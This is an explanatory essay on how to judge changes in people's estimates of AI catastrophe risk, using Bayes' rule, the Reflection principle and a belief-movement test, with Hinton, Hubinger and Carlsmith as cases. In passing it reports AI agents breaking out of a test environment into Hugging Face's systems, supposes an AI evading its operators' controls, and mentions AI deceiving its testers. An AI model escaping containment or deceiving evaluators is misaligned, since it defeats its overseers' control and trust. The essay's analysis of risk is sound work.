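# How to assess changes in a person's estimate of AI risk: new evidence, mood and wording

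## What an estimate of AI risk is, and why it can change

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for the probability a person gives to artificial intelligence (AI) causing a catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and commentators publish these estimates and revise them, sometimes severalfold within a year. A person may revise an estimate because they learned something about AI, because the question was worded differently, or because they had a frightening week, and readers cannot tell which from the new number alone.

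These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, GDN Online reported, but he worried that the technology might soon improve itself. He did not explain how extinction would happen.

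The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, about the figure. Hinton answered that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". He added that an estimate of 1% would be silly, according to a Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). These remarks are compatible, since a person can be unable to choose between 10% and 20% and still be confident that 1% is too low. In October Hinton gave the Guardian a figure of 10 to 20% for extinction over the coming decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number was not based on science or research. According to another Chinese article, 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

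In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that this "ritual exchange" is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI. People make forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, as well as to make better decisions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting for the result. This method works poorly for a forecast that everyone will die. Harford is more favourable to a project Tetlock has joined, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of humanity. People can observe whether the smaller ones happen. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

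Harford's complaint is about the level of a P(doom), which nobody can score in time. A change in a P(doom) can be checked in more ways, because we can compare the new number with the earlier one and the person may have given a reason for the difference.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It need not come from counting past cases, and for AI extinction there are none to count. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) objects to Hubinger's figure for this reason. Gold argues that listeners take "10%" from an alignment lead for an expert measurement, when it rests mostly on prior belief and judgement. But he grants that such probabilities can help a person compare beliefs and update them with new information. That concession matters most for judging a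 revision, because although the starting number may be little better than a guess, arithmetic still limits how far a given piece of evidence should move it.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false. A credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose that someone with this credence in an AI catastrophe learns that an AI system has evaded its operators' controls. The likelihood ratio of that observation is how much more probable it is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If she would expect such an incident with a probability of 40% in a world headed for catastrophe, and of 10% in a world that is not, the ratio is 4. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

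new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 to 19) × 4 = 4 to 19

Odds of 4 to 19 are a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imagined worlds, 50 end in catastrophe, and the incident happens in 20 of those and in 95 of the other 950. She now knows that her world is one of these 115, of which 20, or about 17%, end in catastrophe.

An observation that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should leave the credence unchanged, however alarming it is. A ratio of 1/4 lowers a credence of 5% to about 1.3%. Moving from 5% to 50% requires a ratio of 19, so anyone who makes that jump because of one news story is treating the story as 19 times as probable in a doomed world as in a safe one. The ratio is itself a judgement, and careful people will disagree about it, but it is a narrower and more definite question than AI risk as a whole.

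### What a P(doom) has to specify

Bayes' rule relates an old and a new credence in the same claim. Before comparing two P(doom) estimates, a reader therefore has to check that both concern the same outcome, deadline and cause, and rest on the same assumption about whether anyone builds advanced AI.

Estimates of AI risk can refer to different outcomes. Hubinger's was for the death of all humans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios. Hinton has given the same 10 to 20% for extinction and, in an interview that Fortune covered, for AI systems taking over, which people might survive. He called the takeover estimate a "wild guess". Unless stated otherwise, AI catastrophe here means an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. This includes any rapid extinction caused by AI, so a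 consistent person must give catastrophe at least as high a probability as rapid extinction by the same date. Hubinger therefore disagrees with the AI forecasters Harford describes by more than the difference between their percentages, because the forecasters gave less than 5% to a broader outcome over a longer period.

Estimates of AI risk often lack a date or lose it when other people repeat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, notes that many experts give no date. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. A person's view can also change while their percentage stays the same. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over forty years is about 0.26% a year, while 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, four times as much. Hinton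 told the BBC that the period in which he thought disaster might come had shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less, a change that his headline percentage mostly doesn't show.

"Doom" can be caused by people who use AI to build biological weapons or by AI systems that escape human control. If a person who counted only loss of control starts to include biological weapons, her estimate will rise even though she has learned nothing new.

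The assumption about advanced AI matters because many estimates are conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming that something else happens. The forum essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several current meanings of the term, among them death from AI within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, and shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date, gives catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, and sees no danger otherwise. Her overall estimate is 10%. If rapid progress persuades her that AGI is 90% likely by that date, her estimate rises to 18%, though she thinks AGI is exactly as dangerous as before. Estimates also depend on how much prevention a person assumes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study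 of 272 experts, fixed a five-year horizon and addressed mitigation explicitly, because otherwise some experts would have assumed the best case and others the worst, making the spread of answers impossible to interpret.

### Four causes of a changed number

A person's P(doom) can change because of new observations, because she has reconsidered old arguments, or because the question, the method or her state of mind is different.

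New observations are the clearest reason for an estimate to change. In 2026 a group of AI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In his October interview, Hinton cited the break-out as the kind of event that people had considered pure fantasy a few years earlier. Such an event can justify a higher estimate, but how much higher depends on what the person expected beforehand. If they already thought a break-out of this kind was nearly certain whether or not AI ends in catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and their estimate should barely change.

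A person can also have good reason to change their estimate when nothing new has happened, because people haven't worked out everything that follows from what they already know. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A decades-old argument may therefore be new to them. If they revise their estimate after weighing both the argument and the replies to it, they are making a justified correction, though a late one. Someone who rereads only one side's arguments will tend to move toward that side whether or not it is right.

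An estimate of AI risk measures something different when the question or the method changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which two descriptions of AI able to do human work produced median arrival dates more than 69 years apart. Published lists of P(doom)s can also mix answers to different questions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, appears at 10 to 20% in a March 2023 list by Astral Codex Ten (2023), at about 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and at 46% in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. He gave the 46% in 2023, as his credence that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 22% for an AI takeover. The lists can therefore make his estimate seem to have risen steeply when they are read in date order. Hinton's figure depends on his method. He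 said in 2024 that he personally put the risk above 50%, and that he reached 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. If he stopped making that allowance, his public figure could more than double without any new evidence.

States of mind, such as fear, low spirits or the vividness of a scene just read, justify a change in a credence only when the feeling itself carries information, as it sometimes does. The test, as for any other evidence, is whether the feeling would be more probable if the danger were real than if it were not. A security engineer who feels uneasy after a day with an AI system's logs may have noticed a pattern that she cannot yet put into words. But if her unease comes from a bad night's sleep, she would have felt it whatever the logs contained. Before GPT-5 existed, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that meeting an AI system "in the flesh" makes it seem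 more real at a gut level, yet anyone could already predict that much better systems were coming, and could worry accordingly. Feelings can also hold a credence down. Carlsmith's own gut feeling had been more sceptical than his reasoning, and he had come to give it less weight.

Some changes in an estimate have hardly any cause. Christiano wrote that he gives different numbers on different days, occasionally because he has considered new evidence but usually because the numbers are an imprecise measure of what he believes. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about 4, as much as the evidence did in the worked example above.

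### Why the causes are hard to separate

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) describes with unusual candour how his thinking changed. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and turned to AI safety, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Gowers agreed and decided that he ought to think harder about the subject. Part of him had resisted doing so because he feared the moral duties that a high estimate would bring, and he wondered how he would look his small grandson in the face. Over the next weeks, extinction risk became widely discussed and he learned the more disturbing details of the Hugging Face break-in. At a conference dinner, another mathematician who had moved towards AI safety gave him *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he had been avoiding, and he finished it within a day. He came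 to think that his earlier objections were of a kind that had long had standard replies.

Within about six weeks, Gowers encountered new facts, old arguments and persuasive people, and his reluctance to look at the arguments weakened. To know how much each contributed to the change in his estimate, we would have to know what he would have thought if he had read the book but missed the dinner, or heard of the break-in but not joined the panel. He doesn't claim to know, and finds it hard even to separate ideas he has read from ideas he came up with himself. Reluctance to look at arguments can also keep an estimate lower than the evidence warrants. When that reluctance fades, the rise that follows may have an emotional cause and still be correct.

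Outsiders know less than the person does about why an estimate changed. 凤凰网科技 noted that Hinton had not said why his time window had shrunk, then offered its own reasonable guess that he was responding to the billions AI companies had spent and the marked improvement in their recent models. When he left Google in 2023, Hinton did give a reason: he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people, Fortune (2023) reported. In the same remarks, he said that whether people expect superintelligence to turn out well depends on whether they are optimists or pessimists. A settled temperament can explain why two people give different estimates, but not why one person's estimate changes.

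Hinton also said that he could not discuss AI safety freely while Google was paying him. Coxon made a similar point about executives and senior researchers, saying that they choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. A person's public P(doom) can therefore jump because they have changed jobs, even if their private estimate has stayed the same.

Only the person herself has direct access to her estimate, but she remembers only some of what changed it. If someone asks her for a reason months later, she will probably give the most respectable one she can think of, which is usually a piece of evidence. She may well be right, but her saying so is only weak evidence that she is. A note written at the time is better. In the week of Hubinger's post, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) wrote in *P(doom)* that he thought AI would not cause an extinction event and that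 his main worry was its effect on people. He wrote this partly so that he could look back at it in a year or two. If his view has changed by then, he can compare his new reasons with the ones he gave at the time. A longer series of dated numerical estimates would also allow statistical tests.

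## The rules of probability on how a belief may move

Even two estimates are enough for a first check, because the laws of probability limit what a person can expect to believe later. Take the woman in the earlier example, who gave AI catastrophe 5% and rose to about 17% on learning that an AI system had evaded its operators' controls. She could have worked out beforehand where each possible outcome would leave her. The incident happens in 115 of her 1,000 imagined worlds and takes her to 17.4%. It does not happen in the other 885, and 30 of those end in catastrophe, which is 3.4%. Weighting each later credence by its chance brings her back to where she started:

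0.115 × 17.4% + 0.885 × 3.4% = 2% + 3% = 5%

This holds for any claim H and any observation E. Either E happens or it doesn't, so the probability of H is the probability of "H and E" plus that of "H and not E". Each of these is the chance of the observation multiplied by the credence in H given that observation, written P(H | E):

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

If she will learn whether E is true and then adopt P(H | E) or P(H | not E) as her new credence in H, her credence today must equal the average of those two values, weighted by how likely she now thinks E and not E are.

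The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* is named after this rule and illustrates it with an account from Spee, a confessor to many accused witches. If a woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said that the devil had detained her. The rule forbids this because if an observation would raise a credence, its absence must lower that credence, though often by much less. In the example of the incident, its occurrence adds 12.4 points and its absence subtracts 1.6.

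People can easily break the rule by neglecting the small reductions. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) describes someone who will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but will stay at 50% if it lands tails. Her credence in heads is 50% today, but her average credence tomorrow is 75%. A person who raises her P(doom) after every alarming AI incident and doesn't lower it during quiet months makes the same mistake, and her estimate will rise whether or not AI is dangerous.

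### A ceiling on large rises

The average rule also limits how likely a person can think it that her estimate will multiply. Suppose her credence is 1%, and let *a* be the chance she gives to holding 10% or more on some later date. Those cases alone contribute at least *a* × 10% to the average. The remaining cases cannot contribute less than zero, because no credence is negative. Since the average has to come to 1%, *a* is at most one in ten. For a credence p that might grow x-fold:

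a × (x × p) ≤ p, so a ≤ 1/x

The same ceiling holds for the chance of *ever* reaching 10%. If she writes down her credence when it first reaches 10% and ignores everything she learns afterwards, the overall average is still 1%, because her credence at that moment already equals the average of those that might follow. The earlier argument therefore still applies. She can put the chance at the full 10% only if she expects her credence either to reach 10% without overshooting it or to fall to zero, so most people should give less.

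Joe Carlsmith applies this bound to sceptics in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he later called even that too generous and doubted that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense. Someone who does adopt the number must think there is at most a one in 10,000 chance that they will ever see evidence that raises it to 0.2%. If an impressive new model then moves them to 1%, that is consistent only if they had given a model that impressive at most a one in 50,000 chance, and few people were that sure about the next generation of AI. The same bound applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% certain of doom gives safety a 0.01% chance, so they can give at most a 1% chance to their certainty ever falling to 99%.

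Some people say they will start worrying when a respectable authority does. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who stays below 0.1% until the argument for doom appears in a journal like *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks such a paper is 10% likely and expects it would take them above 1%, that possibility alone adds more than 0.1% to the average of their possible future estimates. By their own reckoning, they are already above 0.1%.

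A rise from 1% to 10% doesn't prove that a person made an error, since they may have given it nearly a 10% chance beforehand. Counting the people who made this move doesn't show whether a group erred either, because they all read the same news. If sixty of a hundred people at 1% later reach 10%, that is six times as many as we would expect, but one surprising year could properly have raised most of their estimates together. To judge them, we need to know how probable they thought such a year was beforehand.

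The limit on the chance of ever reaching a given credence also applies only to credences, and a stated number is only a rough report of one. Someone who steadily believes 10%, but says anything from 5% to 20% depending on the day, will eventually say 20%. Paul Christiano's remark that he might say 66% one day and 33% the next describes this kind of imprecision. If those were real credences, a rise from 33% to 66% could be at most 50% likely. The fall back to 33% would raise his credence in a good outcome from 34% to 67%, which could be at most 51% likely. The chance of five such round trips would be at most about one in a thousand. The researcher Katja Grace suggested a kinder explanation to Carlsmith, that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once and that different parts come to mind on different days. Statistical tests can be used to look for this kind of excess movement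 in a longer record.

### Why a rational person can predict the direction

Under the average rule, a rational person can predict which way her credence will probably move, as long as the expected change is zero. People often assume she can't, because if she could, she would move now. Carlsmith's counterexample is a voter who is 99% sure that Donald Trump won an election and is about to open the newspaper that reports the result. She should be 99% sure that her credence will rise by one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly, so she has nothing to correct. If she moved to 100% now because she expects the rise, she would be claiming a certainty she does not have.

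When the evidence is good, people should usually expect to become surer of what they already believe. So someone who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely should expect to grow calmer over time, as safety methods improve or feared behaviour does not appear. For this reason, Carlsmith treats a sceptic's steadily growing worry as a red flag.

Evidence can still move a belief away from the truth for a while. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, give the case of Alice, who is 90% sure that a die is fair and gives a 10% chance that it is loaded to show a five on one throw in five, instead of one in six. Suppose that it is loaded. Her first throw still has an 80% chance of showing another number, which would lower her credence that the die is loaded to 9.6%. A five would raise it to 11.8%. Weighted by the loaded die's real chances, her credence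 after one throw averages 10.06%, slightly closer to the truth than where she began, although she will probably have moved away from it. Francetich and Kreps also show that evidence is unlikely to move a belief very far from the truth. By their formula, if a person gives safety 90% and the world is in fact safe, there is less than a 5% chance that her confidence in safety will ever fall below 10%.

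Some people who think the risk is small should still expect to become more worried. Grace gives the example of a boat on a river. You are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and you know that if there isn't one, a sign one mile ahead will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 80% × 10% = 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing the sign, and your credence will then rise to 10%. Otherwise you will see the sign, and your credence will fall to zero.

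Many estimates of AI risk have the form q × r, where q is the chance that someone builds AGI by a given date and r is the risk of catastrophe if they do, with no risk otherwise. Evidence that AGI is coming, but not about whether it is dangerous, can raise the estimate only as far as r, which is an increase by a factor of at most 1/q. A person who thinks AGI is 80% likely can expect her estimate to grow by a quarter. If she thinks it is 50% likely, she has an even chance of seeing her estimate double. More generally, she should give at most a 1/x chance to her estimate growing by a factor of x, so any rise she considers more likely than not has to be smaller than a doubling. Someone who says "I'm at 2%, but I'll probably be at 10% when we get closer" should already be above 5%.

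How the worry develops depends on the order in which evidence arrives. The river example works only because you cannot hear from a mile away whether the waterfall is big. If dangerous AI would show itself early, for instance by deceiving its testers, then a person who expects AI to be safe should also expect reassuring results along the way, which would offset some of the rise in worry. Carlsmith thinks we should expect some such clues and look hard for them, but that some dangers may give little warning.

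An estimate with a deadline also changes as time passes. Grace's second example is an afternoon car trip that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The risk of an accident that day rises slowly as departure approaches and cancellation becomes less likely, then falls during the drive as less time on the road remains. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, spread evenly, and five years pass without one, her estimate for the original deadline should be about 5.3%. If she still says 10%, she has become more worried, and she needs a reason as much as someone whose number went up.

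### Checking an estimate against its parts

Carlsmith found a fault of this kind in an estimate of his own. In a report of 2021 he put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He also gave 65% to anyone building the advanced AI systems that would make it possible, systems able to plan and act on their own. Dividing one by the other gives the risk he was assigning if such systems came to exist:

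5% / 65% = 7.7%

That implies about 92% confidence that humanity would be fine even then. When he imagined facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he did not expect to feel 92% safe, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

Soon afterwards Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate. On his original figures, certainty that the systems were coming would have raised it only from 5% to 7.7%, so faster AI progress could not explain the whole rise. The rest had to come from evidence that such AI was more dangerous than he had thought, or from correcting a mistake. He says he may have seen some worrying evidence in between, but suspects he had simply been wrong.

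His other example concerns a future model, GPT-6. Suppose a person is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart", whatever that means to him. He gives doom 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. His estimate today should be:

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

But it is hard to take seriously a model that does not yet exist, and a person may put the risk at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% otherwise, which makes 18% overall. Then he sees that the model is scary smart, and his estimate rises to 50%. Carlsmith shows the inconsistency with a bet, ignoring the problem of collecting the money after doom. While his estimate is 18%, the person agrees to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. The sale takes effect only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. He expects the ticket to be worth $20 in that case, so the price looks good. When the time comes, he values the ticket at $50 but has to sell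 it for $30.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, so readers can try this on themselves by recalling, or preferably looking up, how likely they once thought it that models this capable would exist by now. Learning that an event has happened can multiply any credence by at most one over the probability the person gave that event, because "doom and the event" cannot be more probable than doom. A reader who had thought such models 80% likely can therefore justify raising her P(doom) by at most a quarter, from 20% to 25%, for example, just because they now exist. If it has doubled, there must be another reason. She may have learned what the models do when unsupervised, or seen more experts become alarmed, or she may not have considered models like these when she made her earlier estimate.

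### Whether to trust one's later self

All of this assumes that the person's later credence will be the one her evidence supports. Without that assumption, the average rule becomes advice to trust whatever she will come to think. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, defended this advice in 1984 as the Reflection principle. In symbols, where P₀ is her credence now and P₁ her credence later:

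P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

If she supposes that she will later give A a probability of r, she should give it r on that supposition today.

David Christensen replied in 1991 with an imaginary drug, LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you learn that you are about to take it, Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now, which is absurd. Memory loss causes the same problem. William Talbott pointed out that a person eating spaghetti tonight may know that she will later forget the meal and put the probability that she had spaghetti at only 10%, because she has it one night in ten. She should still be confident now that she is eating spaghetti.

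Carlsmith's fear-of-flying case is the closest to AI risk. A person with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane. She should not raise her estimate beforehand, because her fear on board will not be evidence about the plane's safety. Carlsmith still tends to trust his future self about AI, because that self will have seen far more of it, and he treats this trust as a matter of judgement. He insists that a person who would count her future fear as insight should not dismiss her future calm as complacency.

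*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) shows when Reflection follows from the laws of probability. Besides some idealising assumptions, you must be certain that you will learn only true things and will revise your credence by the standard rule, adopting P(H | E) when you learn E. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs subtracts from the later credence the amount by which you expect it to overshoot what the evidence supports. Suppose Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, but he is so eloquent that he will convince you completely either way. If he says heads, there is a 5% chance that he has guessed wrongly. Your credence in heads now, on the supposition that he will convince you of it, should therefore be 95%.

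Briggs's own counterexample concerns a student, undecided about God, who is thinking of joining a university where every professor holds that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her a believer. If it would do so by teaching her to notice evidence that she currently misses, she should move towards belief now. If it would only lower her standards, she should stay where she is. If she expects some of both, she should move part of the way.

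A researcher about to join an AI safety organisation may be in this position. Suppose her estimate is 10%, and she thinks that after a year there it is equally likely to be 30% or still 10%. Under simple Reflection, her estimate today should be 20%. But suppose she thinks that, of the 20 points she might gain, only 5 would come from what she learned and 15 from being around worried colleagues. Then she should treat a future 30% as 15%, and her estimate now should be halfway between 15% and 10%, or 12.5%. The split is a guess, but to make it she has to say in advance how much of the change she would endorse.

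The correction applies only to errors that a person expects to run in one direction. If she expects her estimates to be too high as often as too low, she has nothing to subtract. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described such a reasoner, whom they called Rational Joe, and he obeys Reflection on average.

Van Fraassen originally argued that anyone who violates Reflection will accept a series of bets that is bound to lose money. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that this holds only if people are assumed to be infallible in certain ways. Without that assumption, a person who violates Reflection can still avoid a sure loss if she revises her credences by the standard rule, but a person who uses any other rule remains open to one. This supports the standard rule for responding to evidence without requiring people to trust their later selves unconditionally. Spohn (2023),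 in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise takes Reflection to be about learning and other favourable changes of belief.

Zollman and Dorst agree that Reflection always holds under standard updating, and they find that a person whose opinions are merely unstable loses money in every version of the bets they consider. But someone who is unsure what her own credences are, and does not reliably act on them, might violate Reflection and still be rational. Many people who have given a P(doom) fit that description, so it would be too strict to call each of them irrational for failing the average rule.

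By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest the case on betting. His paper from that year, *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, describes a weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. His own manual shows that his morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive overnight. No one needs to bet against him to see that his procedure is faulty. The paper's General Reflection Principle requires only that a person's current opinion lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. Even this weaker requirement often exposes a problem. A commentator who puts AI risk at 5%, but cannot describe any course of events in the coming year that would leave her below 10%, is in the same position as the forecaster.

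### Old evidence and new hypotheses

The rules of probability describe a person who starts with a complete list of possibilities, has worked out what follows from each, and crosses some off as facts come in. But much real thinking about AI is noticing what follows from familiar facts, or adding new possibilities to the list.

Clark Glymour raised the first difficulty in 1980, and philosophers call it the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists rightly took this as strong support for the theory. But they were already certain of the shift, so its probability was 1, and Bayes' rule gives:

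P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

Under this formula, a fact that everyone already knows can never support anything. One response is to deny that rational people revise their credences only in this way. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey replied to Glymour that if being a Bayesian meant always updating by that formula, he was not one. He was a Bayesian because he held that a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

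Daniel Garber offered a different solution in 1983. The physicists did learn in 1915 that the theory implies the shift. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start, as though people saw all the consequences of their beliefs at once. Garber's proposal lets a person be uncertain whether H implies E and raise her credence in H when she finds out that it does.

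We can treat arguments about AI risk in a similar way. Suppose someone has heard of a strong argument for danger but hasn't studied it, and gives it a 30% chance of being sound. If it is sound, she would put the risk at 20%, and if it isn't, at 2%. Her credence should now be 30% × 20% + 70% × 2% = 7.4%. If she then works through the argument and finds it sound, she can properly go to 20%, although nothing has happened in the world. The average rule still constrains her current estimate, because she can foresee that she might find the argument sound. Saying "I'm at 1%, but I haven't read the arguments" is consistent only if the speaker thinks reading them would be unlikely to change her mind much.

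A hypothesis that a person has never considered is harder to fit into her estimate. When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. A listener who knew of no other route to catastrophe might give that story a probability of 1%. Suppose she later hears of a quite different route and gives it 10%. If the new route doesn't change how likely the film's story is relative to a safe future, she can keep those two in their old ratio of 1 to 99 and divide the remaining 90% between them. The film's story then gets 0.9%, and her estimate of the total risk rises to 10.9%.

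Her estimate has grown almost elevenfold. The ceiling would have given such a rise at most a 9% chance, but it limits only how credence shifts among possibilities a person has already considered, and she had not considered this one. The rules don't require her to give the new possibility 10% rather than 1% or 30%. A cautious person can sensibly set aside some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but she cannot say how probable any particular observation would be if that possibility were true, so she has no likelihood ratio to apply to it. New ideas can lower an estimate in the same way, for instance when someone hears of a safety method she had not known was possible.

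### When "oops" is the right response

Suppose the person who adopted 0.00002% watches AI systems run laboratories with less and less human help, and now finds 20% reasonable. By the ceiling, his old estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever reaching 20%. He may be tempted to choose a much lower figure to avoid having been so badly wrong. Carlsmith advises against this. The old figure may have been far too low, and the person may have adopted it without carefully considering what later evidence could show.

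The arithmetic supports Carlsmith. Suppose there was only a 1% chance that the first number was a careless answer, and that one careless answer in ten later leads to a jump of this size. The probability of a careless answer followed by such a jump is then one in a thousand. That is a thousand times the probability that the first number was a considered estimate of 0.00002% and the person then met one-in-a-million evidence. The larger the violation, the more likely it is that the original number was wrong, in which case keeping the new estimate close to it would preserve the mistake.

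Very small numbers are especially prone to this. Carlsmith imagines someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, reconsiders, and says one in 10⁴⁰. Taken literally, her answers imply that something has just happened that she considered less likely than one in a billion. In fact she has no settled credence that precise, and we can't learn much from either number about how she responds to evidence. Carlsmith thinks that probabilities of AI risk are, unfortunately, a more serious matter.

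When two of a person's estimates conflict, the rules of probability don't determine which one she should give up. Carlsmith judged that his 5% had been too low. Someone who went from 18% to 50% on meeting GPT-6 might instead decide that the 50% came from fright, and return to something near 18%. Carlsmith also warns that the earlier estimate may have rested on evidence the person has since forgotten, so before discarding it she should try to find out what she knew when she made it.

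## What a record of past estimates can show

If a person writes down her estimate every few months, we can check the record without knowing what she read in between or what the right estimate was. People should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should on average leave them more certain. If her estimate swings widely for years and she ends up as unsure as she began, she has probably been reacting to something besides evidence.

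### Movement and uncertainty reduction

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turned this idea into a statistical test. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a series of credences. The uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the fall in p(1 − p) from the first credence to the last. If a person updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction, over any period and for any kind of evidence.

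Their example uses two tosses of a fair coin. Before the tosses, an observer gives two heads a credence of 25%. If the first toss is heads she goes to 50%, and the second toss takes her to 100% or 0%. If the first toss is tails she drops to 0% and stays there. The four equally likely records are:

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
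| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals the reduction in her uncertainty, from 25% × 75% = 3/16 at the start to zero at the end. If she instead learns both results at once, her estimate jumps to 100% one time in four, for a movement of 9/16, and drops to 0% three times in four, for a movement of 1/16. The average is still 3/16. The total movement she should expect is the same whether the news arrives all at once or in parts.

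The equality follows from the rule that a credence today must equal the average of the credences that might replace it. If a person moves from p to q, a little algebra gives:

movement − uncertainty reduction = (1 − 2p) × (q − p)

Since q must average p, the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and so for the whole record. The changes have to be squared because plain distances would give no limit to test against: thousands of tiny shifts in a credence can add up to any total distance.

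When p is below 50%, the formula gives a positive excess if the person's credence rises and a negative one if it falls. Above 50%, the signs are reversed. So people have excess movement if they tend to drift back towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. Most P(doom) estimates are well below 50%, and for them the test comes close to measuring whether the estimate has risen more than it has fallen.

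### Errors that cause too much or too little movement

Augenblick and Rabin connect the test to four common errors. Overreaction means treating new evidence as stronger than it is, and underreaction means treating it as weaker. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to earlier beliefs, and confirmation bias, in their model, means giving them too much.

Suppose someone has a credence of 20% and is about to receive evidence that will either multiply her odds by 4 or divide them by 4. The chance that it will raise them is 32%. Each error in the table doubles or halves the weight she should give to the new evidence or to her earlier belief (as an exponent on the odds). The last column shows the average of her two possible new credences, weighted by their true chances.

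| How she revises | After evidence for | After evidence against | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Overreaction | 80% | 1.5% | 27% |
| Base-rate neglect | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Underreaction | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Confirmation bias | 20% | 1.5% | 7% |

Overreaction and base-rate neglect raise the average above 20%, towards the middle of the scale, and so produce too much movement. Underreaction and confirmation bias produce too little. For cases where many pieces of evidence arrive one after another, Augenblick and Rabin prove the results for base-rate neglect and confirmation bias only where the bias is strong.

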